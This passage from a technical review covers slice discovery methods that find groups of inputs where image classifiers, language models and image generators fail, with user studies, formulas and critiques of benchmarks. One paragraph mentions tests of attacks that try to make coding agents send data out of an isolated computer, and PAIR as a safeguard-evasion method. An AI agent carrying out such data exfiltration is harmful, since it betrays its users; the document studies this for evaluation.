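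| Model | Accuracy in the slice | Accuracy elsewhere | Share of errors in the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated model in Domino's benchmark (photos) | 40% | 75% | 11% |
| Snow example | 70% | 96.3% | 30% |
| SpotCheck classifier with one planted slice | about 0% | 99% | 84% |

For such a SpotCheck classifier, a method that simply returned all the mistakes as one group would pass both 0.8 thresholds without using the pictures. In the snow example, that group would be only 30% snow photos and would cover only 30% of the slice. SpotCheck gets difficult when there are several slices to separate, whereas Domino's simulated settings are difficult because most errors lie outside the slice. This difference alone could make a method do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

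Plumb and colleagues chose complete mislabelling because milder methods mostly failed on the drawn shapes. They tried each alternative on 50 classifiers. When they scrambled half of the labels in a slice at random, 36 classifiers learned the intended faults. At 30%, the highest rate in Domino's benchmark, only five did. When they left the slice out of the training data, none did, because the classifiers still handled the missing combinations of shapes well. So SpotCheck can't reproduce failures on rare groups, even though these are common in practice and were the hardest to find in Domino's benchmark. The researchers say it is still unknown whether mislabelled slices behave like natural ones.

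Planting failures in real photos makes a benchmark more realistic, but then nobody knows all of the model's faults. One hair-colour classifier had a documented weakness on blond men. When Plumb and colleagues looked at a map of its embeddings, they also found a group of blond women playing sports, on whom its average confidence was only 50%. A benchmark that listed blond men as the only true slice would count this group as a false discovery. Measuring the false discovery rate accurately would require checking every coherent group in the data, so the researchers reported it only for the drawn shapes.

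A benchmark can use documented natural failures instead of planted ones, but the documentation may be wrong. An earlier study had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on people's hands to recognise tench, a kind of fish, which suggested that it would fail on tench that nobody was holding. Plumb and colleagues collected 40 new web photos each of tench held by a person, in a net and underwater. The classifier got 40, 39 and 35 right, respectively. The weakness therefore seems to be underwater photos, though a difference of five mistakes is thin evidence. Konforti and colleagues describe the second known slice in CelebA as women with heavy makeup, but their models recognised 98% of women wearing lipstick and only about 70% of women without it, so the description may be the wrong way round.

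Even a complete list of failing photos can be divided into slices in more than one way. Suppose a model fails on every photo that shows snow or was taken at night. The slices could be "snow" and "night without snow", or "night" and "snow without night". If half of the snow photos were taken at night and half of the night photos show snow, a method that returned the second pair would have a discovery rate of zero on a benchmark that listed the first. SpotCheck avoids this by requiring any two planted slices to differ on at least two of the same features. This rule makes the slices' definitions long and similar to one another, which may be partly why methods merge them. On a real model, the number of true slices depends on how someone chooses to divide the failing photos.

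## What people conclude from a slice

Benchmarks with planted failures score the photos that a method returns. A developer with a real model also has to describe each slice in words, and the description can be wrong even when the photos clearly belong together. Johnson and colleagues ran a controlled study to find out how often people describe slices correctly.

### The experiment

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small image network, to recognise objects in everyday photos from COCO, and held out three quarters of the photos. The errors were the model's own, not planted. Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four slices for each of five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, the researchers also made slices from randomly chosen errors, roughly what a developer sees when scrolling through a model's mistakes. That gave 60 slices, 20 from each source.

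Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each read 12 slices without knowing where they came from. For each object, they first saw the model's accuracy and 40 random photos, then the 20 most typical photos in a slice, with a red border around each photo in which the model had missed the object. Their task was to describe one group on which the model underperformed, such as "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", and to mark the photos that fit the description. The researchers asked for a single group per slice because the papers that introduce these methods assume that each slice has only one, and people in a pilot had written descriptions that joined two, such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal. Three students read each slice, which produced 180 hypotheses.

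To test a hypothesis, the researchers ranked the held-out photos of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They wrote rules for borderline cases. For example, a photo of "people feeding a giraffe" had to include a person, with food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They didn't know which method had produced the slice while sorting. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photos, leaving 136. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photos was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 photos that best matched the object's name.

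### How often the hypotheses were right

Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant, and it stayed significant at any threshold between 10 and 40 points.

These percentages depend heavily on the choice of comparison photos. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views first, and those are usually easy for the model. The model recognised 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli" but only 58% of all the broccoli photos. Suppose it recognises 60% of the photos that match a hypothesis about where it fails on broccoli. That is 28 points below the first figure, so the hypothesis counts as correct, but it is 2 points above the second.

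Johnson and colleagues used the first comparison for their main results because CLIP picked both sets of photos and probably favoured easy ones in each. The bias cancels out only if it is equally strong in both sets. They also compared the matching photos with the whole class. In a third version, they kept that comparison but ranked photos by how much better they fit the hypothesis than the object's name. This found more matching photos, and harder ones.

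| Source of the slices | Compared with 100 typical photos | Compared with the whole class | Whole class, harder matching photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All hypotheses | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The three sources rank in the same order in every column, so the study is stronger evidence that Domino helps than that it leads to a correct hypothesis 73% of the time.

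The dropped hypotheses could also have changed the result. About ten of the 60 baseline hypotheses were dropped because too few photos matched them, compared with 16 or 17 of the 60 for each slice discovery method. Even if all the dropped Domino hypotheses were wrong and all the dropped baseline ones were right, Domino would still be narrowly ahead, with just over half correct against just under half. PlaneSpot would lose its smaller lead under the same assumptions.

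Other limits are harder to quantify. Each student wrote 12 hypotheses and each slice received three, so the 136 results aren't independent and the significance tests overstate their certainty. The matching photos came from the same held-out set the methods searched, so some of the errors that shaped a slice may have been counted again in its test. The study covers one small model, and a stronger one might make errors that are harder to describe. COCO's objects are also ones a small child could name. Students were a reasonable choice in that most of these tools are meant for people who build models, but Johnson and colleagues note that clinicians or content moderators might read slices from their own fields differently.

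### Coherent slices and wrong descriptions

Researchers have often judged a slice discovery method by whether people can find a description that fits most of a slice. Domino and PlaneSpot both did well by that standard. On average, students marked about 13 of the 20 photos as fitting their description for each method, compared with 9 for the random errors, and they found the methods' slices easier to describe.

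But the number of matching photos didn't predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Among the hypotheses about Domino and PlaneSpot slices, its rank correlation with the performance gap was 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses about these slices. With fewer than 90 hypotheses, a weak relation is still possible (the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.3), but even that would be too weak to use coherence as a stand-in for correctness.

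This is probably because the methods choose photos based on the model's errors. As Yang and colleagues point out, they don't check that a slice covers every photo a person would include under its description.

Domino and PlaneSpot had almost the same average number of matching photos, and students rated their slices as about equally easy to describe, but Domino led to correct hypotheses considerably more often. Comparing the methods on either of the first two measures alone would not have shown this difference.

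### Disagreement between readers

Three students each described the same 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the slices, including one that everyone described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

Two annotators judged whether descriptions were equivalent, and a pair counted as equivalent if either annotator thought so. They disagreed about 22 of the 48 pairs that counted. If both had been required to agree, the three students could have been unanimous on at most eight of the 40 slices, or 20%. However, the annotators had strict instructions, so "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" counted as different because a photo could fit the second and not the first. Some of the students' disagreements are therefore between similar descriptions that would lead a developer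 to collect much the same photos.

Several descriptions of the same slice can also be correct. If a model fails on snowy photos and on photos taken at night, and a slice consists of snowy nights, one reader may write "snow" and another "night". Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use these differences by listing several hypotheses for each slice and testing them all. A developer working alone would probably test only one.

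Several students said they had wanted to see more than 20 photos, and one wanted to look up other photos to check the description. Johnson and colleagues propose tools that let people do this, and recommend searching for counter-evidence, meaning photos that fit the description but the model gets right.

### Barlow and the practitioners at Microsoft

An earlier study tested whether people could describe slices, but not whether the descriptions were true. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow. Its decision tree uses unnamed coordinates of an embedding, so a person has to work out what each coordinate responds to. To help, Barlow shows the photos with the highest values for each coordinate, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the photos altered to raise the value further, which exaggerates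 whatever the coordinate detects.

The researchers first showed 1,200 of these displays to 312 crowd workers, who on average found more than 800 of them fairly easy to describe. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then spent an hour each with the method, imagining that their team was about to deploy an ImageNet classifier. Each looked at two groups of photos, one chosen because crowd workers had found its main features easy to describe and the other chosen at random. Everyone could describe the features of at least one group, and ten could describe both. The others had trouble when, for example, one coordinate responded to both sky and wires.

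One practitioner thought that the classifier was detecting hair and using it to recognise seat belts. Another thought that it recognised water jugs only in professional photos or against a clean background. The most popular remedy was to collect more data. Barlow reports an error rate for each group, but the group consists of photos on one side of a numerical threshold, not photos that fit the person's description. To check the idea about water jugs, someone would have to test the classifier on jugs against cluttered backgrounds. Singla and colleagues did not run such tests of the participants' conclusions.

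The researchers' own examples have the same gap. A standard classifier misclassified 31% of all purses and 42% of purses with a low value on a coordinate that seems to respond to buckles. "Purses without buckles" is a natural description of the second group, but the 42% error rate applies to purses without buckles only if the coordinate tracks buckles well. Even then, the 11-point difference would be below the threshold Johnson and colleagues used.

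### Interactive tools

Newer tools let users edit slices and test their own ideas. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is one such tool for object detectors. It clusters false alarms and missed objects by the appearance of the object and its surroundings. One model then answers questions about each image, and a language model uses the answers to explain the error and summarize the slice.

Six engineers who work on driver assistance or self-driving cars used VISLIX to examine detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. They quickly recognised many of the failures, such as the car detector's errors around airports and chairs hidden by the people sitting on them. They also added causes missing from the explanations. In the airport slice, one engineer noticed cars that the detector had found but the human labeller had missed.

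Some of the explanations were wrong. According to one, the dog detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog or that the towels and pillows were in the way. Two engineers found some explanations superficial.

One engineer using VISLIX noticed snow in some photos, searched for "Car in the snow weather" and adjusted the results until the slice held five false alarms and eight missed cars. In this slice, 38% of the detections were correct and the detector had found 27% of the cars, compared with about 80% and 78% over all the validation photos. Those percentages work out to just three correct detections in the slice. The engineer concluded that snow on cars, branches and low visibility can hurt the detector. But the slice isn't a fair test of this hypothesis, because the search covers only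 false alarms and misses, and VISLIX adds correct detections only if they lie close to those errors in the embedding space. A snowy scene in which the detector found every car could easily be missing. AdaVision, by contrast, retrieves new photos for each idea.

Yan and colleagues checked the engineers' work indirectly. They trained the person detector for one more round on training photos that resembled eight slices the engineers had saved, and its average precision rose from 75.4% to about 78.5%. Another round on the original training data lowered it to 72.7%. This suggests the slices contained something worth learning. However, the researchers measured the gain on the same validation photos in which the engineers had found the slices, and a better detector doesn't show that any particular description was accurate.

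*AttributionScanner* (2024), which introduced a tool for image classifiers, has a stronger indirect check. Ten machine learning experts used the tool to look for slices in which a classifier relied on the wrong part of the photo. On Waterbirds, they concluded that the model was using the background to identify the birds. To test this, the researchers added noise to different parts of the photos. The classifier was right 83.0% of the time with noise over the background and 82.8% with noise over the bird, so it depended on the background about as much as on the bird. After retraining based on the slices the experts had marked, it was right 86.4% of the time with noise over the background and 79.8% with noise over the bird, and ordinary accuracy had risen from 85.7% to 89.6%.

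The experts' diagnosis was right, but this was an easy case because Waterbirds was deliberately built to link the birds to their backgrounds. All ten experts said they were strongly confident in what they had found. The students found PlaneSpot's slices easy to describe but were wrong about half the time, which is a reason not to read much into such ratings.

Preferences are even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues asked four practitioners to compare HiBug2 with the older HiBug, but did not require them to state a hypothesis that could turn out to be false. All four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion, including how useful its slices seemed for debugging.

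Descriptions of groups of rows in a table are much easier to check. *Divisi* (2025) introduced a tool for exploring such groups and tested it with 13 data scientists on survey answers from 129,880 airline passengers. One task was to find where a model that predicted passengers' satisfaction made the most errors. Eight participants pointed to customers outside the airline's loyalty programme, and seven to people who had given several neutral ratings. The tool calculates each group's error rate over all the matching rows, including those the model got right, so these conclusions don't depend on a selected sample of errors.

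Participants could test their own ideas in the same way. In another task, about unhappy passengers rather than model errors, one participant expected flight delays to matter most. He was surprised not to see them near the top of the list, so he defined a group with long delays and compared its figures with those of the other groups.

### Doctors

Specialists might describe slices from their own field better than students describe photos of broccoli, but there is little direct evidence. The closest studies involve single images. In *MEDebiaser* (2025), physicians used a tool to review a medical image classifier's predictions and correct which parts of the images it focused on. They reviewed 38 images, including 20 that the classifier had got wrong, and reported that they could quickly spot the wrong predictions. They were not asked what the 20 had in common. Two engineers in the study noted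 that correcting so few images had barely changed the classifier's scores.

Expertise may also help least on the images that a slice discovery method is most likely to return. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, collected close-up images of skin that several neural networks had all misdiagnosed. They measured how well human readers agreed with the recorded diagnoses using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 on control images and 0.08 on the misdiagnosed ones, where the readers also agreed less with one another. The readers diagnosed individual images and weren't asked to describe a group, but a dermatologist shown a slice of such images would have trouble telling whether the model had a weakness, the recorded diagnoses were wrong, or the images didn't contain enough information.

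## Slices in language models and image generators

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced DEIm, an early benchmark for text classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels as image classifiers do. The paper also introduced Edisa, a method that finds groups of texts on which a classifier does badly. DEIm sorts those groups under concepts that people can understand.

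A chatbot doesn't choose its answers from a fixed list of classes. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north. It answered Montreal, which is about six degrees south of London. They also asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, and it wrongly answered south. The two mistakes suggest a slice: questions about two cities in which the colder one is further south. Domino can't look for this slice because its mixture model needs a class label for every input, and "Montreal" is a possible answer to only one of these questions.

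More data is easy to get, however. A tester who suspects this slice can write fifty more questions about pairs of cities, half of them with the colder city further south, and count the mistakes. With photos, she would have to find or generate the right pictures. But there is no natural pool of questions to average over, so if a model fails on 40% of her questions, that figure depends on which ones she chose to write.

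### Deciding whether an answer is right

A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but free text needs a *verifier*, which determines whether each answer is correct. A program can do this for numbers, multiple-choice letters, code that it can run, and instructions such as a word limit. For most other text, researchers use a second language model as the judge.

A judge is more reliable when it has a correct answer to compare with. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for failures only on questions with a known answer and leaves open-ended ones to future work. Its judge, GPT-5.2, compares each model's answer with a reference answer. Five annotators with a computer science background checked a sample and agreed with the judge every time.

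The reference answers were less reliable, and the annotators judged about 94% of them correct. In a batch of 100 questions, about six would have a wrong reference, and a model that answered those six correctly would be marked wrong on all of them. These errors would matter little for a model with 75 failures in the batch, but they could account for a fifth of the failures of a model with 29.

A judge without a reference can be badly wrong. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) examined attacks that try to make coding agents send data out of an isolated test computer. In 210 runs of one attack, the judge scored between 73% and 100% of the attempts as successful, depending on the model, but the computer recorded no network command in any of them. The agents had only described the malicious script or written it out as pseudocode. On another attack, the judge scored none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 runs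 as successful, though nine sent data. Slices built on such verdicts would reflect the judge's errors as well as the agents' failures.

### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

ProbeLLM, the method from Huang and colleagues, starts with questions from existing benchmarks that the tested model gets wrong. A language model then writes new questions, and the program uses two search trees to decide how to use a limited number of attempts. In the "Macro" tree, it groups the questions so far by topic, shows the question writer one example from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. In the "Micro" tree, it asks for variations on one question, for example with other names or quantities. The question writer can run Python code and search the web to work out the right answer.

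Each question in a tree is a node, and the questions derived from it are its children. To choose where to continue, ProbeLLM gives every child *v* of a node *u* the score

$$\mathrm{UCB}(v\mid u)=\frac{E(v)}{\max\{1,N(v)\}}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\max\{1,N(u)\}}{\max\{1,N(v)\}}}$$

*N*(*v*) is the number of new questions the search has produced through *v*, and *E*(*v*) is how many of them the model got wrong. The first term is the failure rate so far. The second is large for children the search has rarely tried, and β sets its weight. ProbeLLM moves down the tree, choosing the child with the highest score each time, until it reaches a question that can still take another child. It also uses a similar score to choose between the two trees.

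Suppose the search has produced 40 questions by way of one node, which has three children:

| Child | New questions | Failures | Failure rate | Score at β = 0.5 | Score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| C | 16 | 4 | 25% | 0.49 | 0.30 |

At β = 0.5 the search continues from B, because four questions give only a rough estimate of B's true failure rate. At β = 0.1 it stays with A, where it has found the most failures.

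### From failures to descriptions

ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 compare each wrong answer with the reference answer and describe the error. It embeds this description together with the question, because an embedding of the question alone would mostly group failures by topic. An arithmetic slip and a misread instruction, for example, could end up together because both questions were about physics. ProbeLLM then clusters the failures with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves scattered points unclustered.

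To describe a cluster, ProbeLLM gives a language model a few failures from the centre and a few from the edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right. For the questions about cities, the central failures might all involve a colder city further south. An edge failure might involve two cities at nearly the same latitude, paired with a similar question where the difference in latitude is larger. The correct answers are included to keep the language model from writing a description as broad as "questions about geography".

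This guards against descriptions like "parked cars" in the earlier example, which also fitted many photos the model got right. But a handful of paired successes is too few to measure how often a description fits correct answers, so a description that is too broad can still get through.

One published description covers a task in which the model had to design a public library database that would avoid storing the same fact twice. The model created a separate table for authors but also left an author column in the table of books. The description includes this mistake, which can be checked against the answers. It also includes the claim that the model seems to copy common templates without checking the rules, but this is a guess about the cause, and the method doesn't test it. The example also doesn't fit the idea of a known answer well, since many different designs for a library database would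 be correct.

### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the new questions wrong. Because ProbeLLM searches for failures, these error rates measure how well it found them and are a poor guide to the models' general accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM's questions produced more errors than those of two earlier methods on all five benchmarks. For questions based on a set of short programming tasks, the error rate was 90%, compared with 46% for AutoDetect and 38% for PAIR. The researchers note that PAIR was designed to find prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

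They also compared the clusters with those formed from the same models' failures on the original benchmarks:

| Model | Clusters from benchmark failures | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

When the researchers clustered equal numbers of failures on ProbeLLM's questions and on the original benchmark questions, few clusters contained both kinds. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds weaknesses that the benchmarks miss. Some of the separation may come from style, because a language model wrote all of ProbeLLM's questions and none of the originals. The clusters were fairly stable. The researchers ran the clustering algorithm with 25 different settings, and two failures that shared a cluster under at least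 one setting did so under 55% to 82% of the settings on average, depending on the model. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the failures belonged to no cluster.

The same five annotators judged the clusters and their descriptions. Shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. On average, they rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness in diagnosis. These scores show that the descriptions fit the failures they were based on, but the students in Johnson and colleagues' study also wrote descriptions that fit the photos they were shown, and about half of those were wrong. Huang and colleagues don't report testing whether the descriptions predict new failures, which would mean writing new questions from a description and counting the errors.

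The closest thing to a predictive test is a training experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained two models on a mix of questions the models had answered correctly and incorrectly. The models improved on a set of difficult questions that ProbeLLM had found, most clearly with 150 to 200 training examples, and their scores on the ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same. The training used the questions but not the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't test whether the descriptions are true.

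### Adding a described weakness to a question

*TRUE* (Yang, 2026) proposes a more direct test for reasoning problems. A language model compares a tested model's wrong solutions with correct ones and writes possible failure modes as conditions that are either present or absent, such as an irrelevant number in the question. It then adds these conditions to problems the tested model had solved and removes them from problems the tested model had failed. If a description is right, adding its condition should make the tested model fail, and removing it should let the model succeed.

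Several conditions can act together, so Yang measures each one's share with a *Shapley value*:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{f_i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{f_i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all the conditions, and *v*(*S*) is the model's accuracy when the conditions in *S* are present. The formula averages the effect of adding condition *f*<sub>*i*</sub> over all possible orders of the conditions. Suppose a model solves 90% of a group of problems, 60% when they need a unit conversion, 80% when they contain an irrelevant number, and 30% when they have both. The unit conversion lowers accuracy by 30 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its value is −40. The irrelevant number lowers accuracy by 10 or 30 points, so its value is −20. The two values sum to −60, the full drop from 90% to 30%.

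This works only if the rewriting changes nothing else. A language model that adds a unit conversion may also make the problem longer, and the extra length could cause the errors. As with generated photos of snow, a fair comparison would also need problems that the language model rewrote without adding the condition.

### Clustering tasks by which models fail on them

FailureScope groups tasks mainly by which models fail them. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, with results for 18 models. The method keeps the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models failed. It gives each task a list of 18 numbers, one per model, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. It then adds a text embedding of the task, weighted at 10% against 90% for the results.

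Fifty-five percent of the results were missing, mainly because 12 of the models had scores on only three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with the model's average pass rate. Clustering then produced 25 groups. Most groups contained tasks from several benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 labeled each group based on five examples.

The groups are not well separated. For a single task, the silhouette score, which GEORGE uses to choose its number of clusters, is

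$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance to the other tasks in its group and *b* is its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a task exactly between two groups gets 0. The average for FailureScope was 0.119, which means that a typical task is only about 12% closer to its own group than to the next one.

Saban defends this figure with a permutation test, which keeps the groups fixed, shuffles each model's results among the tasks, and recalculates the silhouette score. Shuffling preserves each model's pass rate but removes any tendency of the models to fail on the same tasks. In 1,000 repetitions the score averaged −0.085 and never came close to the 0.140 of the unshuffled data (a repeat run had given 23 groups and a slightly higher score than the original).

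The test is much weaker than it looks, because the algorithm chose the groups to fit the original results and never chose new groups for the shuffled results. If someone tossed 18 coins 1,253 times and clustered the rounds by which coins came up heads, the clusters would fit those tosses slightly but not the shuffled ones, so meaningless clusters would also pass the test. A fair version would cluster each shuffled dataset separately, which Saban avoided because of the computation required.

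Even a fair version would show only that models tend to fail on the same tasks. That would be true if some tasks were harder than others, even without 25 kinds of weakness. The filled-in gaps could also create structure, since tasks from the same benchmark tend to have gaps for the same models. How Saban filled them had a large effect. Using zeros instead of averages raised the silhouette score to 0.774 and reduced the number of groups to ten.

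Many of the recorded failures may also not be real. All four recent models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of mostly basic Python problems, but only 4 of the 164 tasks from HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. They all failed 356 of the 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU, but none of the 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge. In one group of tasks, about business governance, the recent models failed 93 to 100% and the older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. A scoring fault, such as a checker that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format, is a more likely explanation than such uneven ability. MBPP and MMLU supply 809 of the 836 tasks that all four models failed, so a scoring fault there would affect most of the clusters.

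The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.4-nano checked ten tasks from each of 15 groups in an earlier version and judged that 55% fitted their group's label. The share was 93% for the arithmetic groups and 30% for the parts of the largest group.

The groups were more useful for planning tests. Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the others, and ranked the groups by how badly the left-out model did on each. A sample of 50 tasks that covered every group recovered this ranking with a Kendall's τ of 0.81 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation), compared with 0.34 for a random sample and 0.64 for one balanced by benchmark. With 100 tasks, it was no better than the balanced sample. Saban also predicted which groups the left-out model would mostly fail on, using the most similar other model, with an AUC of 0.88. This predicts how a new model will do on old tasks, but it doesn't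 show that a model will fail on new tasks that fit a group's label.

Saban applied the same method to 363 conversations with five models and got six groups with a silhouette score of 0.92. A high score is easy to reach here because five pass/fail results can form only 32 patterns, and conversations with the same pattern have zero distance between them. The largest group held 162 conversations, most of them six turns deep, on which all five models failed. In another group, only GPT-5.4 failed, which Saban attributes to the test software.

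### Asking a person about a few examples

A person may recognise a kind of mistake without being able to describe it. In *active slice discovery*, she judges whether particular examples belong together, and a small classifier learns the slice from her answers. She then labels the examples the classifier is least certain about, and the cycle repeats. For the questions about cities, she would confirm that the one about Ulaanbaatar shows the same mistake as the one about Montreal.

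Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments from a public toxicity dataset. They used Llama 3.1 8B to turn each comment into numbers, and took labels from the dataset instead of asking a person. For the "disagree" slice, one of several based on readers' reactions, the best classifier identified members with 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels, about 2% of the 12,504 available. Labeling the comments the classifier was least certain about worked better than labeling random ones. Slices based on identity, such as comments about Christians or women, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in each share obvious words. The "disagree" and "sad" slices were harder, and a simpler classifier barely improved on them with fewer than 1,000 labels.

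The 85.8% figure is difficult to interpret without knowing how common the slice is. If 15% of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. The experiment measured how well the classifier recognised members of slices that people had already defined. It doesn't show that the method can find an unknown slice, or that a toxicity detector does worse on these comments than on others. The simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, but needed 3,500 labels to reach 81.0% with ordinary embeddings.

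### Searching the prompts of an image generator

An image generator's input is already a description. If a generator often fails on "a wooden table", the prompt names the slice, and anyone can produce more examples by running it again. Failure Atlas therefore searches for failures directly, using a vocabulary of things and attributes that Chen and colleagues compiled for it.

The method first tests each thing alone, such as "dog", then with one attribute, then with two. A template turns each combination into a sentence, and the generator makes 25 images from it. Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that reads images, then answers multiple-choice questions about what each image shows. The options include similar things from the same category, "others" and "can not answer". If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the combination counts as an error slice, and the search skips every longer combination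 that contains it, such as "jumping dog" if "dog" fails.

This shortcut assumes that adding an attribute never makes a prompt easier. Chen and colleagues mention strawberries as a possible exception, since "a red strawberry" is less ambiguous than "a strawberry", but think such cases are rare. The search also trains a small network to predict which combinations will fail, and testing those combinations first made the search find failures about twice as fast.

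| Combination | Stable Diffusion 1.5: tested | Failed | SDXL Turbo: tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing alone | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| With one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |

SDXL Turbo is the better generator, but it has more error slices in total (439,942 against 247,430) because it passed more of the short prompts and the search therefore tested more of the long ones. The failure rate also drops when prompts go from one attribute to two, but only because the search had already skipped the pairs that failed.

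Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 84% of the combinations with one attribute. Because Failure Atlas uses a fixed threshold instead of a performance gap, much of its list reflects that the generator is poor at attributes in general.

Some of the reported failures may be the judge's mistakes. People agreed with the judge, Qwen2-VL-72B, on 96% of the things in the images, but on only 84 or 86% of the attributes (Chen and colleagues give both figures). If the judge wrongly rejected 14% of correct images at random, a generator that drew an attribute correctly every time would still score below 80% on about one in eight sets of 25 images. The real share of false alarms is probably smaller, because the published score also includes the judge's answers about the thing itself, which are more reliable.

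To look for causes, Chen and colleagues counted how often each thing and attribute appeared in a sample of one million captioned images from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data. Those that the generator handled badly were rarer on average. But the generator also failed on some fairly common ones, such as badminton, where it often distorted the racket or the shuttlecock.

### How old the tested models are

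Most of these results describe models that their makers have since replaced:

| Method | Models tested | Age in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2 | newest about ten months |
| FailureScope | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and others; 12 older open models | newest released in 2026; open models mostly two to three years |
| Active slice discovery | Llama 3.1 8B | over two years |
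| Failure Atlas | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL Turbo | about four and three years |

Yang's experiments include GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5, but in a different part of the framework, which checks whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. Chen and colleagues also tried some prompts on two newer image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux.1-dev, without running a full search. Stable Diffusion drew red tomatoes when asked for pink ones, and Flux struggled with bent keys and square cameras.

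Huang and colleagues compared successive models and found that the average error rate on ProbeLLM's questions fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) to 29% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), while the number of failure clusters fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's clusters concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised kind of spectroscopy. They conclude that newer models have fewer weaknesses and that these are in narrower subjects.

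The error rates support the first half of that claim better than the cluster counts do. With the same number of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had about 300 failures to cluster and GPT-5.2 had about 115, and fewer failures usually form fewer clusters. Among small models from Mistral, the error rate fell from 81% to 57% between September 2023 and December 2025, but the number of clusters was 16 both times. The count also depends on which model writes the questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, ProbeLLM found ten clusters for GPT-5.2, twice as many as with the original question writer.

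## How much of a model's failure can be put into words

Some failures are easy to put into words. "Collapsed lungs without a chest drain" is short, describes a real weakness, and is something a doctor can check. But a method can return ten descriptions this good that together miss most of the model's errors, and a developer could not tell this from the descriptions alone.

### Coverage and lift

Error coverage, the share of all errors that fall inside a group, measures how much of the failure a description accounts for. It needs a second number beside it, because a description can cover many errors just by covering many inputs. *Lift* is the error rate in the group divided by the overall error rate. For a slice *S* in a dataset of *n* examples,

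$$\mathrm{coverage}(S)=\frac{|S|}{n}\times\mathrm{lift}(S)$$

For the snow photos, coverage is 5% × 6 = 30%, which leaves 70 of the 100 errors unexplained. The description "any photo" would cover all 100 errors with a lift of 1, while a description that fitted only one photo, a misclassified one, would have a lift of 20 and a coverage of 1%.

Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can count the slices a method missed in a real dataset. A developer can still measure coverage on any labelled dataset, because that requires counting errors rather than slices.

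The purses that Singla and colleagues found with Barlow show why both numbers matter. Purses with a low value on the "buckle" coordinate account for 64% of the classifier's errors on purses, but they are also 47% of all purses, so the lift is only 1.35. The classifier still gets 21% of the other purses wrong.

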